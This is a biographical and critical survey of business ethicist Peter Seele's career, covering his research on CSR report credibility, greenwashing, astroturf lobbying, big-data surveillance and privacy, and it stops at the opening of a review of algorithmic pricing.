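# Peter Seele: career and work on business ethics, digitalization and AI

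## Education, academic posts and editorial roles

Peter Seele is a philosopher and economist who has taught business ethics at the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, since 2011. He first studied late antiquity, religion and money, then what companies claim about their social and environmental conduct. In the mid-2010s he turned to big data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI).

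Seele came to AI through corporate communication. Companies had for years published reports on their good works, and some of those reports were self-flattering. When technology companies began to publish ethical principles for AI, these were open to the same suspicion. In 2022, Seele and his regular co-author Mario D. Schultz applied the older critique to AI, using the term "machinewashing" for misleading behaviour by an organization about how ethical its AI or algorithms are.

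Business ethics is the study of how companies and people in business ought to behave and how they do behave. It covers philosophical questions, such as whether a bank may profit from a customer's ignorance, and empirical ones, such as how many banks do. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does, or says it does, for society and the environment beyond making a profit. Political CSR is the theory that companies act as political players, for instance when they set labour standards where a state has none, and must therefore earn legitimacy in public debate. The theory takes its model of debate from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who called for deliberation, or reasoned public discussion among those affected. Greenwashing means making a company look more environmentally or socially responsible than it is.

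### Degrees and posts

According to AbeBooks' author page *Peter Seele*, Seele was born in Germany in 1974 and studied at Oldenburg and the Delhi School of Economics, earning a Diplom in economics and a Magister in philosophy and theology. He then earned two doctorates, one in economics from Witten/Herdecke, a private university in western Germany, and one in philosophy from Düsseldorf. USI's profile page *Peter Seele* also lists two years as a business consultant in Frankfurt but gives no dates. He lectured at the Delhi School in 2000 on India and its gold, and in 2003 on the emigration of skilled workers.

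Seele's Düsseldorf dissertation dates from 2006, according to IxTheo's catalogue entry *Seele, Peter 1974-*. He then moved from Düsseldorf to the Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities (KWI) in Essen as a post-doctoral researcher. There he also became managing director of the Center for Responsibility Research, and he worked as an adviser on creativity, ethics and the prevention of corruption. A chapter he wrote in Polish, on what a code of ethics contributes and what it looks like, reflects this advisory work. It appeared in a 2008 volume on sport without corruption that Poland's interior ministry helped to publish.

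Seele began writing about corporate image-making during his years in Essen. In 2007 he examined how Deutsche Bank had brought the collection of New York's Museum of Modern Art to Berlin, and treated the exhibition as a marketing strategy. A working paper from the same year dealt with the use of blue and green in company advertising. The University of Basel's list *Items where Author is "Seele, Peter"* includes a short German article on "greenwash" and "bluewash" that he published with Ludger Heidbrink in 2008. He was therefore writing about greenwashing well before he held a chair in the subject, and some fourteen years before he applied the idea to AI.

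Seele was assistant professor at Basel's Center for Religion, Economy and Politics from 2008 to 2010. In 2011 he moved to Lugano as assistant professor for corporate social responsibility and business ethics, and he later became professor there. The Globalist's author note *Peter Seele* gives his title as Professor of Corporate Social Responsibility and Business Ethics, which the note in Seele and Zapf's *Behind the Cloud* shortens to Professor of Business Ethics. Neither note gives the date of the promotion. He still teaches, and USI's course page *Ludovico Giacomo Conti* lists him and Conti, with whom he has written on AI ethics boards, for five courses in 2026–2027: business ethics, communication and marketing ethics, CSR, sustainable finance and ethics, and public affairs.

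The move to Lugano changed how he published. Up to 2011 he wrote mostly alone and largely in German, for theologians, philosophers and scholars of religion. Afterwards most of his articles were in English, in management and communication journals, and many had co-authors, including Irina Lock and Lucia Gatti. His books were still mainly in German. USI's list of his publications, which runs to 2023, contains 87 journal articles and 15 books, though a few entries appear twice.

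### Early books

The Basel library dates *Brains and Gold*, Seele's 189-page study of India, to 2007, while a bookseller dates it to 2005. The book starts from a conflict between the rules of global competition and the subcontinent's cultural traditions. According to the publisher's description, Seele looks at how competition changes these traditions and how they in turn affect the way competition works. He uses the two examples named in the title. The "brains" are highly skilled Indians who work abroad. In a related 2007 chapter, he wrote of a "Hindu cosmopolitan caste" and of the institutional change that such migrants bring about at home. Gold had been the subject of his 2000 lecture in Delhi, where he discussed economic thresholds alongside religious rules. The approach belongs to institutional economics, which studies how laws, customs and shared beliefs shape what people do in markets.

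In *Philosophie der Epochenschwelle* ("Philosophy of the Epochal Threshold", 2008), Seele asks what had to happen for the Middle Ages to begin, and looks for the answer in the life of Augustine of Hippo (354–430). Augustine started as a teacher of rhetoric and a philosopher in the Roman manner, and became a priest, a bishop and finally a father of the Church. His life crosses the line that historians draw between two eras. More than 160 of the book's roughly 260 pages are about him.

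The idea of a threshold comes from the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, and Seele devotes a chapter to him before turning to Augustine. Blumenberg held that nobody witnesses a change of epoch, that no date or event marks it, and that historians can locate it only afterwards, by comparing thinkers on either side. Seele chose Augustine, who stands on both sides himself. The title of an early talk Seele gave in 2001, "The threshold is a zone", is a fair description of his approach, which treats the change as a period that people live through. In a 2009 essay he described the "semi-barbarians and semi-Romans" of late antiquity, for whom the exceptional state had become normal.

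In 2016 Seele spoke to the Swiss Society of Philosophy in Geneva on whether anyone may legitimately speak of a "digital age", and a book chapter followed in 2018. He judged the question by Blumenberg's concept of the threshold between eras, which he had already used in his work on Augustine. This is the clearest link between his scholarship on late antiquity and his later criticism of digital technology. It also shows some caution about talk of revolutions, since Blumenberg argued that people living through a change of era are badly placed to announce it.

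The Augustine book probably grew out of the Düsseldorf doctorate. Seele presented the subject at that university's Institute of Philosophy in 2004, the dissertation followed in 2006, and the book came out in 2008 in an academic series for philosophical research. There is less evidence that *Brains and Gold* grew out of a doctorate. An economic study of India would suit the one from Witten/Herdecke, where he gave a lecture in 2003 on age-old rules that people rearrange every day, but the Basel library's record lists the work only as an authored book.

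At Basel, Seele studied religion and money together. His inaugural lecture in 2009 took its title from an old German saying that money is the earthly god. He had already proposed adding "institutional faith" to economic theory, and in another 2009 lecture he asked whether money can exist without faith in it. The question arises because people accept a banknote in the expectation that others will accept it from them, and without that expectation the note is just paper. The 2008 financial crisis made the subject somewhat more urgent, and Seele drew on Augustine to write about the credibility of state bailouts. He also applied economic tools to religion, asking what kind of investment a sacrifice is and whether taking part in rituals brings an economic benefit.

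Seele and Lucas Zapf, who had coordinated a network of business ethicists together at Basel, later wrote about the perception of the market as a deity. Their article "The markets have decided" (2015) is about the ethical consequences of delegating responsibility to markets in this way. A manager who says that the market has decided to close a factory, for example, omits the people who made the decision. Seele and Zapf published a book on the same theme in 2017, *"Der Markt" existiert nicht* ("'The Market' Does Not Exist").

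### Institutional and editorial roles

In 2009 Seele founded EBEN-Switzerland, the Swiss branch of the European Business Ethics Network, with Christoph Weber-Berg of Zurich's Hochschule für Wirtschaft, a business school. Seele became its chair and still held the position after he moved to Lugano. The branch was formally established that September at the European network's conference in Athens, and operated as a non-profit association with an unpaid board. *Gründung des Schweizerischen Netzwerks für Wirtschaftsethik EBEN-Switzerland*, Seele's report on the founding, set the branch three tasks: building international contacts, strengthening the place of business ethics in Swiss universities, and communicating ethics. The third task covered sustainability reports, codes of conduct and the way organizations present their own ethical commitment, which he saw as ranging from real values to marketing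 and even greenwashing. These topics made up much of his research programme over the following decade.

Participants in the opening event in Zurich on 10 December 2009 represented two other strands of Swiss business ethics. Peter Ulrich, the retired head of the Institute for Business Ethics at the University of St. Gallen, argued that ethics within business cannot be separated from the question of how to justify and organize the market economy as a whole. Andreas Scherer of the University of Zurich, one of the main theorists of political CSR, sat on the panel. The panellists agreed that ethics lectures have little effect when taught separately from the rest of a business degree.

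Seele directs the Ethics and Communication Law Center in Lugano, which works on the overlap between law and ethics. According to USI's *Ethics and Communication Law Center (ECLC)*, its research focuses on the area between voluntary and mandatory rules, as in CSR, and extends to cyber law and the legal and ethical problems of the digital age. Its members also teach doctoral students about privacy, data protection and plagiarism. Seele has published with two of the centre's professors, writing about India's mandatory CSR law with Bertil Cottier and about sustainability criteria for public purchasing in Switzerland with Federica De Rossa.

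He has also headed USI's Studium Generale, a programme of general studies outside the students' main subjects. In 2012 he and Katrin Seele surveyed such programmes in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. According to USI's record of his funded projects, he began in 2013 to develop and test a "Studium Sustainale" that combined general studies with sustainable development. The panel in Zurich had wanted ethics inside the business curriculum, whereas Seele's proposal, published in 2016, was for an extracurricular course. Such a course is easier to set up, but students can miss it more easily.

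IWE-HSG, the institute Ulrich once led, has since made Seele a guest professor of corporate social responsibility and an associate member, according to its undated page *Peter Seele*.

His editorial work consists mainly of books. He edited a collection on economics, politics and ethics in ancient practical philosophy (2011). With the Basel theologian Georg Pfleiderer, he published *Wirtschaftsethik kontrovers* (2012), a set of opposing positions on business ethics from theory and practice, and two volumes on capitalism as a religion in crisis (2013 and 2015). In 2015 Seele and Lock issued a call for papers on digitalization in *Sustainability Science*, and two years later the journal published their three-page piece on the same theme, which suggests they guest-edited a single collection of articles. His USI profile lists no standing seat on a journal's editorial board.

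### Two papers on the discipline

Seele also studied such boards. In *Business Ethics without Philosophers* (2016), published in *Metaphilosophy*, he starts from the grammar of "business ethics". The noun is "ethics", so the field is part of applied ethics, which belongs to ethics and therefore to practical philosophy, a branch of philosophy. Yet he observes that people who work in business ethics today seldom meet colleagues from philosophy. Their colleagues come from business studies and increasingly use quantitative methods.

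To check the impression, he compared the current editorial boards of the three top journals with "business ethics" in their titles to the boards listed in their first issues. Philosophers were in the majority at all three journals when they began, but by the time of his study, scholars with doctorates in business mostly ran them. He discusses six possible explanations and ends with suggestions for bringing philosophers and business ethics back together.

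Editorial boards are a sensible place to look because editors help decide which work the field gets to read. However, the evidence shows a change of personnel and only indirectly a change of content, since a scholar with a business doctorate can write a philosophical argument and a philosopher can run a survey. Two snapshots also cannot show whether philosophers were pushed out, because the boards would also shift if business schools simply hired more ethicists than philosophy departments did. Seele's own record also complicates the complaint. He holds doctorates on both sides of the divide, and not long before the paper appeared, he and Lock had published an article on quantitative content analysis as a method for business ethics research.

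Seele took a more conciliatory line in *What Makes a Business Ethicist* (2018), which the *Journal of Business Ethics* had published online two years before it appeared in print. He uses four examples of gatekeepers to show that business ethics has become an established field within general management, and he accepts that many newcomers have no formal training in philosophy. He proposes critical thinking, rather than a degree, as the common denominator, and draws on the post-colonial theorist Edward Said to define a business ethicist in the broadest possible sense.

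The definition includes a wide range of people but limits what work counts. Seele would exclude research that follows the logic of the business case, which justifies ethics by its benefits to the firm, for example by arguing that a firm should cut its emissions because customers will reward it. He argues that such studies belong in more instrumental business journals, unless the author asks whether justifying ethics this way is itself ethical.

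Historians and physicists should ideally think critically too, so the criterion must refer to moral questions to pick out ethicists in particular. The exclusion may also cover some of Seele's own work. One of his funded projects, from 2017, had the subtitle "Does it pay not to engage in greenwashing?", which is on its face a business-case question. He could reasonably answer that finding out whether deception pays is part of criticizing it, but many of the authors he would exclude could give the same answer.

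Other philosophers have defined business ethics by subject matter. *What Should Business Ethics Be* includes a wide range of normative questions, such as what consumers owe, where markets should stop and what justice requires in international trade, but takes no position on whether everything now called business ethics forms a single field. On this view, a scholar's doctorate does not determine whether their work counts as business ethics. Descriptive studies, such as those measuring how far readers believe a company's report, are harder to classify, and Seele has produced many of them.

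## Studies of company reports, greenwashing and lobbying

Seele did much of his empirical work with Irina Lock, a communication scholar whose doctorate he supervised. Both joined USI in 2011. Lock finished her doctorate in 2015, stayed as a postdoctoral researcher until 2017, and then became assistant professor of corporate communication in Amsterdam. She has been professor of strategic communication in Jena since the winter of 2022–23, according to the University of Jena's page *Prof. Dr. Irina Lock*.

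Lock's dissertation, *Credibility in CSR Communication* (2015), brought together four papers she wrote with Seele. He was first author of the opening paper on theory, and she was first author of the three on methods and measurement. The division of labour was not strict, since both wrote questionnaire items. One of the papers describes their general procedure of starting from an ethical question, counting features of texts and then interpreting the counts ethically. They continued to publish together after Lock left Lugano, mainly on lobbying.

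Their shared subject was the "credibility gap", a phrase that dates from the 1960s, when it referred to presidential speeches about the Vietnam War. Lock applies it to companies. One of her examples is PepsiCo, which said it had a responsibility to help solve problems such as obesity while the calories in its drinks rose by 13 per cent worldwide.

### Habermas and the typology

Habermas distinguishes strategic action, in which people use speech to get a result, as a salesman does, from communicative action, in which they try to reach an understanding. In communicative action, each speaker must be ready to defend four validity claims: that what they say is true, sincere, understandable to the listener, and appropriate to the social context the two share.

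Suppose a clothing company's report contains the sentence "We cut water use at our dye works by 30 per cent because we care about our neighbours." The sentence is understandable only if readers can tell what fell by 30 per cent (total water, or water per shirt) and since when. It is true if meter readings confirm the figure. It is sincere if the company acted out of concern for the neighbours, rather than because the water authority ordered the cut. Whether it is appropriate depends on the company's relationship with the people it addresses. If the neighbours have complained for years about dye in the river, even an accurate figure for water use does not deal with their complaint.

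In *Instrumental and/or Deliberative?* (2015), Seele and Lock apply these claims to political CSR. In this theory, companies must earn moral legitimacy, which means that people accept them after an exchange of reasons. This exchange only works if the participants can believe one another, so legitimacy requires credibility. It also matters whether people can reply through the channels a company uses to communicate.

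Seele and Lock divide the tools of CSR communication into instrumental ones, which serve the company's own aims, and deliberative ones, which should allow open discourse, participation, transparency and accountability. They also separate published tools from unpublished ones. Press releases, brochures, most CSR websites and CSR reports are instrumental and published, while strategy papers, compliance handbooks and codes of conduct are instrumental and mostly internal. Among the deliberative tools, blogs, wikis and Twitter are public, while stakeholder round tables, employee hotlines and intranet forums usually are not.

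Fourteen case studies from the literature illustrate the scheme. In one, the mining company BHP Billiton used CSR reports, a newsletter and press releases to communicate with people living near a mine in Western Australia. After the mine closed, the company kept only the press releases, which illustrates how easily a company can shut down a one-way channel it no longer needs.

The main weakness of the typology is that it sorts channels, whereas Habermas's distinction is about what speakers are trying to do. A company can use a blog just to broadcast its own message, and Seele and Lock themselves mention ExxonMobil's as an example. They accept that the boundary is blurred and that the scheme still needed empirical testing. CSR reports also fit awkwardly, because the typology puts them on the instrumental side, where tools "cannot, per definition, be deliberative", yet Lock and Seele went on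 to judge them by Habermas's four claims. They justify this by arguing that a credible report can help a discussion between a company and its stakeholders even if it is not a discussion itself.

### The credibility of reports

Lock and Seele published their study of European CSR reports in 2016, and Lock's dissertation contains an earlier version. They started with 320 companies in the leading share indices of Switzerland and the ten largest economies of the European Union, and obtained 237 reports in English, mostly from 2013. Three coders spent 613 hours coding the reports, and software measured readability and tone. In checks, the coders agreed on about 87 per cent of their decisions, a figure not corrected for chance agreement.

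The coders scored each report from 0 to 10 on each validity claim. For truth, they looked at whether someone had audited the report, how many standard indicators it covered and whether it explained its methods. The sincerity score depended on whether the company identified its most important impacts and risks, described its dialogue with stakeholders and had systems for managing CSR. The appropriateness score depended on whether the report covered what investors, employees and non-governmental organizations (NGOs) would want to know. For understandability, the coders looked at whether the report was up to date, easy to navigate, readable and balanced in its use of positive and negative words.

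The average report scored 5.74. Sincerity (6.78) and appropriateness (6.71) scored higher than truth (5.16) and understandability (4.82). Since understandability hardly correlated with the other three, Lock and Seele treated it as a precondition of credibility rather than a part of it, as Habermas had done in his later writings. Without understandability, the average rose to 6.22.

They then looked for what makes a report credible. Reports scored higher if they followed the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a voluntary standard for what such reports should cover, and if they reached one of its higher grades. Longer reports also scored higher. The company's size, its reporting experience and the environmental impact of its industry made no significant difference. Legal requirements to report had no consistent effect either. France and Spain both required CSR reporting, but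 Spanish reports averaged 7.39 and French ones 5.68.

The finding about the guidelines is weaker than it looks, because Lock and Seele also used GRI indicators to build the credibility scores, so some of the correlation results from their method. A company that reports on more indicators gains points for truth and appropriateness, and it is also likely to get a higher GRI grade. The plus sign in the top grade, A+, stands for external assurance, which also counts towards the truth score.

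Coders can establish from a report that an auditor signed off the water figure at the dye works, but they cannot tell whether the figure is right or whether the company cared about its neighbours. The scores record signs of credibility in the text, so measuring the gap between what a company says and what it does would require evidence of its actions.

In *Measuring Credibility Perceptions in CSR Communication*, Lock and Seele (2017) developed a questionnaire called PERCRED ("perceived credibility") to find out whether readers believe company reports. According to the dissertation, they reviewed 161 articles and drafted 98 statements, which a panel of experts helped them cut to 25. They tested these on 169 and then 124 business students, and on 225 members of a German-speaking online panel, and kept 16. Readers rate on a five-point scale how far they agree with statements such as "The text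 is not misleading."

In the last test, participants read an excerpt from one of four anonymized reports. The content analysis had rated two credible and two not credible, but the readers' ratings, which averaged 3.22 out of 5, did not differ significantly between the two pairs. Lock took this as evidence that the credibility gap persisted. A simpler explanation is that each participant saw only one section, and nobody can tell from a section on employees whether an auditor checked the rest. Ordinary readers may also not notice the features that the coders counted, in which case better reporting would do little for a company's credibility with them.

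The test also showed that readers hardly distinguished truth from sincerity. The two had loadings of 0.99 and 0.97 on overall credibility, where 1 would make them indistinguishable from it. Habermas's distinction is clear in the example of the dye works, but a reader who can check neither the meters nor the motive has little reason to rate truth and sincerity differently.

Seele and Lock had originally planned to study how financiers, employees and NGOs perceived the best and worst reports, as part of their project for the Swiss National Science Foundation, *The "Credibility Gap" in CSR Reporting*. Students and volunteers from an online panel are easier to recruit, but they are not the main users of CSR reports.

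How authentic people find a text also doesn't establish whether it deserves to be believed. In *Fabricating CSR authenticity*, Illia, Ballester-Ripoll and Clausen (2025) presented AI-generated testimonials about Shell's social responsibility in a study with 480 participants. Those with low exposure to the testimonials perceived more authenticity than those with none, but the effect tapered off at high exposure. A company could therefore raise its ratings without changing its conduct.

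### Lobbying

A company may publish a good report on climate change while paying lobbyists to oppose a climate law. In a 2016 article on "deliberative lobbying", Lock and Seele addressed this kind of conflict and asked whether corporate political activity and CSR could stop contradicting each other. In their view, lobbyists can contribute to policy-making by taking part in deliberation.

Astroturf lobbying, named after a brand of artificial grass, is lobbying disguised as a grassroots campaign. An organization creates or pays for a group that pretends to consist of concerned citizens. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, describe it as manipulating authenticity so that an organization's communication appears sincere. In Habermas's terms, an astroturf campaign can fail on sincerity even if every statement in it is true. In *Where Grass Has No Roots* (2016),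 Lock, Seele and the public relations scholar Robert Heath proposed "shared strategic communication" as an answer to the practice.

In *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, Lock and Seele (2017) used a Swiss case to test how people react to astroturf lobbying. Before a 2013 referendum on curbing executives' signing bonuses and severance pay, a student job agency looked for students to post online comments against the proposal. The students were to pose as critical citizens, using email accounts opened under false names. The agency was working for the public relations firm that ran the business federation Economiesuisse's campaign against the proposal. The federation denied any involvement, and a co-owner of the firm and the head of the agency said they had acted on their own account.

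Lock and Seele turned the story into a short text about a fictional country. They also wrote a second version, in which a student association openly allied itself with the business lobby. They invited 220 business students at a German university and randomly assigned them to one of the texts. The article's introduction lists 138 participants, but only 82 valid answers remained after checks on language and attention.

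On a seven-point scale, students who read about astroturfing rated their trust in the organization at 2.82 on average, while those who read about the open campaign rated it at 3.58, a statistically significant difference. Perceived authenticity averaged 3.30 for astroturfing and 3.74 for the open campaign, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Both campaigns scored below the middle of the scale on both measures.

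Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference in trust to the texts, at least for these students and this case. There is weaker evidence for Lock and Seele's conclusion that perceived frequency lowers trust. Students who thought such practices were common trusted the organization less, but Lock and Seele asked about frequency rather than varying it, so distrust may equally lead people to assume the practice is common.

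The experiment also measures how readers react to astroturfing they know about. Lock and Seele argue that astroturfing does not benefit companies in the long run, but a company that expects to escape detection will want to know whether hidden astroturfing works. Testing this requires showing people a fake campaign without telling them what it is. According to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*, Charles Cho and colleagues had already done this. They built fake astroturf and grassroots websites about global warming and tested them on over 200 students.

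### Greenwashing

Seele's main co-author on greenwashing is Lucia Gatti, now at the University of Trento. In *Greenwashing Revisited*, Seele and Gatti (2017) argue that existing definitions put too much weight on the company's intention to mislead and leave out unjust allegations. They treat a green message as a signal that the public uses to judge a company. An accusation of greenwashing makes the signal look less reliable, and the company can lose its legitimacy as a result of the negative story that follows.

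Seele and Gatti classify cases by whether the message is misleading and whether anyone has accused the company. If both are true, they call it greenwashing, so an outside accusation helps to create greenwashing in the full sense. An accusation against an honest message is "false greenwashing", and a misleading message that nobody has challenged is "potential greenwashing". If the message is honest and nobody has accused the company, there is no greenwashing.

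The definition is practical because researchers can observe accusations but can rarely observe intentions. Its category of false greenwashing also covers honest companies harmed by unfounded accusations. However, a company that deceives everyone has only "potentially" greenwashed under this definition. This differs from how people normally talk about deception, since a forged banknote is a forgery before anyone notices. The definition also relies heavily on NGOs and journalists, who have limited time and tend to watch famous brands. It explains how companies lose legitimacy better than it explains what they do wrong.

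Two experimental papers with Gatti and Pizzetti deal with what happens after greenwashing comes to light. *Firms Talk, Suppliers Walk* (2019) is about blame in supply chains and introduces the term "vicarious greenwashing". Typically, a brand advertises decent working conditions while one of its suppliers runs an unsafe factory, and the public has to decide whom to blame. *Green lies and their effect on intention to invest* (2021) examines how greenwashing affects people's willingness to invest. If it deters investors, companies have a financial reason to be honest, although people don't always invest as they say they would. Seele, Gatti and Conti have since written a book, *A Comprehensive Guide to Greenwashing Phenomena, Contexts, and Trends*.

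### The objection to Habermas

The main objection to this body of work is that Habermas's ideal is too demanding for corporate speech. Companies communicate to sell, recruit and avoid regulation, and they have far more power than most of the people they address. Scherer, the political CSR theorist from the Zurich panel, and his co-author Guido Palazzo thought it naive to expect argument alone to settle all conflicts in business. They relied instead on Habermas's later theory of deliberative democracy, which leaves room for bargaining.

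Seele and Lock replied that the four validity claims are no more idealistic than the equality of power that deliberative democracy presupposes. This shows at most that both theories are demanding. A better reply, which also appears in the dissertation, is that a theory can be useful without being realistic, so the four claims can serve as a standard even if no report fully meets them. However, Habermas meant the claims for a conversation in which the listener can challenge the speaker, and the measurements apply them to reports, which readers cannot challenge.

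A second objection is that nobody had shown empirically that credibility brings legitimacy. Lock and Schulz-Knappe (2019) made this point in *Credible corporate social responsibility (CSR) communication predicts legitimacy* and set out to test the link. They showed 321 members of a German online panel the CSR website of an anonymous clothing label, adapted from the retailer C&A's site, and measured its credibility with the PERCRED questionnaire. Participants then chose which of two CSR projects the label should add. Some learned that they had a say in the decision, while others only stated a preference. The label's choice then either matched the participant's or did not.

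People who found the website more credible were more likely to accept the label's decision (a standardized effect of 0.24) and to say they would buy its products (0.48). Having a say made no significant difference to either, but getting the preferred project made the decision more acceptable (0.29).

This supports the theory only in part. Lock and Schulz-Knappe showed all participants the same website rather than varying its credibility, so people who already liked such companies may have rated everything more favourably. Willingness to buy is also a poor measure of legitimacy, since people buy from companies they disapprove of. Seele and Lock were concerned with moral legitimacy, which depends on participation, and participation had no effect in the experiment. That result is limited evidence against the theory, however, because picking one of two projects involves much less than deliberation.

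In the same year, Schultz and Seele took up the first objection in a handbook chapter on business legitimacy, which discusses greenwashing and credibility "beyond Habermasian idealism". The wording suggests that Seele no longer thought the ideal sufficient. His work with Gatti had already moved in this direction, because an account based on accusations does not require anyone to seek agreement. An accusation can damage a company's legitimacy even if the company wants to protect its sales and the accuser wants publicity.

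## Surveillance, privacy and algorithmic pricing

Seele's content analyses of CSR reports did not show what companies had done. From about 2015 he tried to address this with big data, the large, growing collections of digital records that sensors, phones and business software produce. If a water meter publishes its readings every minute, for example, it is harder for a company to make its water use look better than it is. Such monitoring also puts the company under surveillance, along with anyone whose activity appears in the data, and Seele soon began writing about this problem too.

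### Surveillance in the service of sustainability

In *Envisioning the digital sustainability panopticon*, Seele (2016) presents a thought experiment modelled on the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, and inmates behave as if a guard is always watching because they cannot tell when one is. In Seele's version, real-time data replace the tower and make unsustainable conduct visible. For instance, a sensor downstream of a dye works could show at any hour what the factory was discharging, and the chance that someone was checking might stop the discharge.

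Seele presents this as a vision and assesses it against ten quality criteria that Wiek and Iwaniec proposed for visions in sustainability science. He also discusses its totalitarian potential. In the accepted manuscript of *Envisioning the Digital Sustainability Panopticon*, he contrasts it with negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by others. The published abstract instead uses the phrase "paradox of freedom", which usually refers to the way unlimited freedom lets the strong take away the freedom of the weak. A factory that is free to pollute a river limits what people downstream can do with it. That is a good reason to monitor factories, but a much weaker reason to monitor households, whose shopping and heating also affect the climate. The same monitoring system would also work equally well for an operator with bad intentions.

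*Predictive Sustainability Control* (2016) moves from monitoring to forecasting. Seele asks whether algorithms could have prevented BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico or the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. He bases his approach on predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to forecast where crimes will happen or who may be involved. He reviews the literature on predictive policing, groups its methods, functions and legal and ethical problems, and applies the result to companies.

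Under the resulting definition, analysts would identify companies for "mutual deliberation, supervision and intervention". They would try to prevent environmental, social and governance harm, solve past scandals and find likely future offenders. Their work would cover companies' own sustainability management, partnerships with stakeholders, and regulation. The data would come from a digital "planetary nervous system" and from company filings in XBRL, a standard format that lets software read business reports. Seele ends with open questions about governance, data protection and privacy, and with doubts about whether the system would be legal or effective.

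There are serious doubts about whether it would work. Police forces record thousands of burglaries, but factory collapses are rare, which makes them hard to forecast. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 factories will collapse within a year, and that a system flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Inspectors would receive about 1,009 warnings, of which 9 would be correct. This could still be a sensible way to choose which buildings to visit, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. Relying on company filings would also bring back the problem of self-reporting, which big data was supposed to solve. At Rana Plaza, cracks had appeared the day before the collapse and an engineer had called the building unsafe, yet managers ordered people back to work. The workers needed someone with the power to keep the building closed rather than a better forecast.

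In their 2017 contribution to the feature on digitalization in *Sustainability Science*, Lock and Seele examined who holds the data. Stakeholder theory, which the philosopher Edward Freeman introduced in 1984, puts the company at the center, surrounded by the groups that have an interest in it. Lock and Seele put sustainability at the center instead, making the company one stakeholder among others. They then sort stakeholders by whether they generate, collect or use big data. For example, a phone user generates location data, a network operator collects it, and a city may use it to plan bus routes. The scheme helps assign responsibilities, but the people who generate the data usually have the least say in what happens to it.

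Other work in the feature was less positive about technology. One study of digital teaching in developing countries found that teachers could not manage the switch back to ordinary lessons when the power failed, and that pupils lost interest and concentration. Digital teaching could therefore widen the educational gap it was meant to close.

### Peace rooms

Seele and Dirk Helbing, a professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, proposed a more participatory use of big data. In war rooms, military and intelligence staff use large amounts of data to work through crisis scenarios. In *We Need Peace Rooms, Not War Rooms* (The Globalist, 2017), Helbing and Seele point out that a system trained on past decisions will tend to repeat them, so it will suggest war if governments answered earlier crises with war.

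A peace room would use similar technology under an international mandate to address threats to peace and prosperity. It would be more transparent than a war room and operate within a democratic framework. Interdisciplinary scientific teams would do the work, supervised by ethics experts. Many stakeholders would be involved, and NGOs and ordinary citizens could take part. Helbing and Seele connect this proposal to Habermas and say that the technology for his deliberative democracy now exists.

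Their main example is a "City Olympics", in which cities of similar size would compete for the best energy-saving and crisis-proof solutions. Every two years the cities would share what they had learned, and open licences would let anyone develop the results further. Another example is a hackathon on earthquakes in San Francisco, where participants proposed one app for reporting damaged infrastructure and another for asking neighbours for help.

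A one-page version, *Sustainable development* (2017), appeared in *Nature* a week later, and a book chapter followed in 2019. The proposal is easier to accept than the panopticon, since people contribute data for a purpose they can see. But Helbing and Seele don't say which body would grant the mandate or why a government in a crisis would listen to a peace room. Their examples, in which cities share technology and neighbours help one another, leave out the conflicts of interest that war rooms deal with.

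### Two books on privacy and machines

Also in 2017, Seele and Zapf published *Die Rückseite der Cloud*, later translated as *Behind the Cloud*. Its English subtitle, "A Theory of the Private without Secrecy", distinguishes privacy from secrecy, which people often treat as the same thing. A diary in a locked drawer is both private and secret, whereas holiday photographs on a company's server are private because strangers may not look through them, but not secret from the company, whose software can analyse them. Without secrecy, privacy depends on what those who hold the data are allowed to do with it.

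One objection is that this gives up too much. Encryption can keep a provider from reading what it stores, so the loss of secrecy is often a business decision that lawmakers could reverse. But a shop has to know what its customers order, and encryption cannot stop it from using that knowledge against them.

The title of Seele's 2020 book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Maschinisierung des Menschen* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Mechanization of Human Beings"), draws attention to people becoming more like machines, whereas public debate mostly concerns the reverse. A warehouse worker who follows a scanner's instructions all day is a simple example. Assembly lines did something similar a century ago, so AI is at most the latest cause. USI counts the book among his key publications, along with a 2021 essay on "The Machine Stops", E. M. Forster's 1909 story about a society that depends on a machine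 for everything and collapses with it.

### Mario Schultz and the watch industry

Mario D. Schultz completed his doctorate in communication sciences at USI summa cum laude in 2020, under Seele's supervision. His dissertation, *Corporate Social Responsibility & Information and Communication Technology in the Digital Age*, applies political CSR to digital technology. By the time he finished, he and Seele had published their handbook chapter on business legitimacy.

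One chapter develops the idea of "data-deliberation" from the case of the starry sky beetle, an invasive insect that kills broadleaf trees and has reached Bavaria and Switzerland. No company or authority can deal with the beetle alone. Schultz argues that companies can take part in public deliberation by sharing data, which adds something concrete to a theory that had mostly concerned talk. Another chapter proposes that sharing-economy platforms use their data for the common good and become more democratic, because they have taken on public roles without the legitimacy these require.

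Schultz and Seele's *Networked Surveillance for Good?* (2020) is a more empirical study of blockchain, a shared digital record stored on many computers so that no single participant can secretly change an entry. A watchmaker can use blockchain to give each watch a digital identity and trace it from the workshop to the buyer. Swiss luxury brands have good reason to want this because they face counterfeits and black and grey markets.

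Schultz and Seele surveyed luxury watch experts, then conducted in-depth interviews, and drew their categories inductively from the answers. They identified the industry's main challenges and four characteristics of its transformation, and developed the concept of "networked surveillance". Writers on surveillance tend to treat it as either harmful or protective, and the concept is meant to bridge the two views. According to Schultz and Seele, companies can use the same data to control a supply chain and to learn from it.

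These findings reflect expert opinion, so they cannot show whether blockchain reduces counterfeiting or improves conditions at suppliers. A blockchain protects an entry from later changes, but it does not make the entry true, and a dishonest dealer can attach a genuine record to a fake watch. Experts in the watch trade are also closer to those who would do the monitoring than to the workers whose activity would be recorded, and the workers may see less benefit in it.

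### The review of algorithmic pricing

A review of algorithmic pricing by Seele, Schultz, the philosopher Claus Dierksmeier and the marketing scholar Reto Hofstetter appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2021, and it also forms a chapter of Schultz's dissertation. It opens with a story from 1999, when Douglas Ivester, then head of Coca-Cola, discussed a vending machine that would charge more on hot days. He thought this fair because a cold drink is worth more to people in a stadium in summer, but the public accused the company of gouging.

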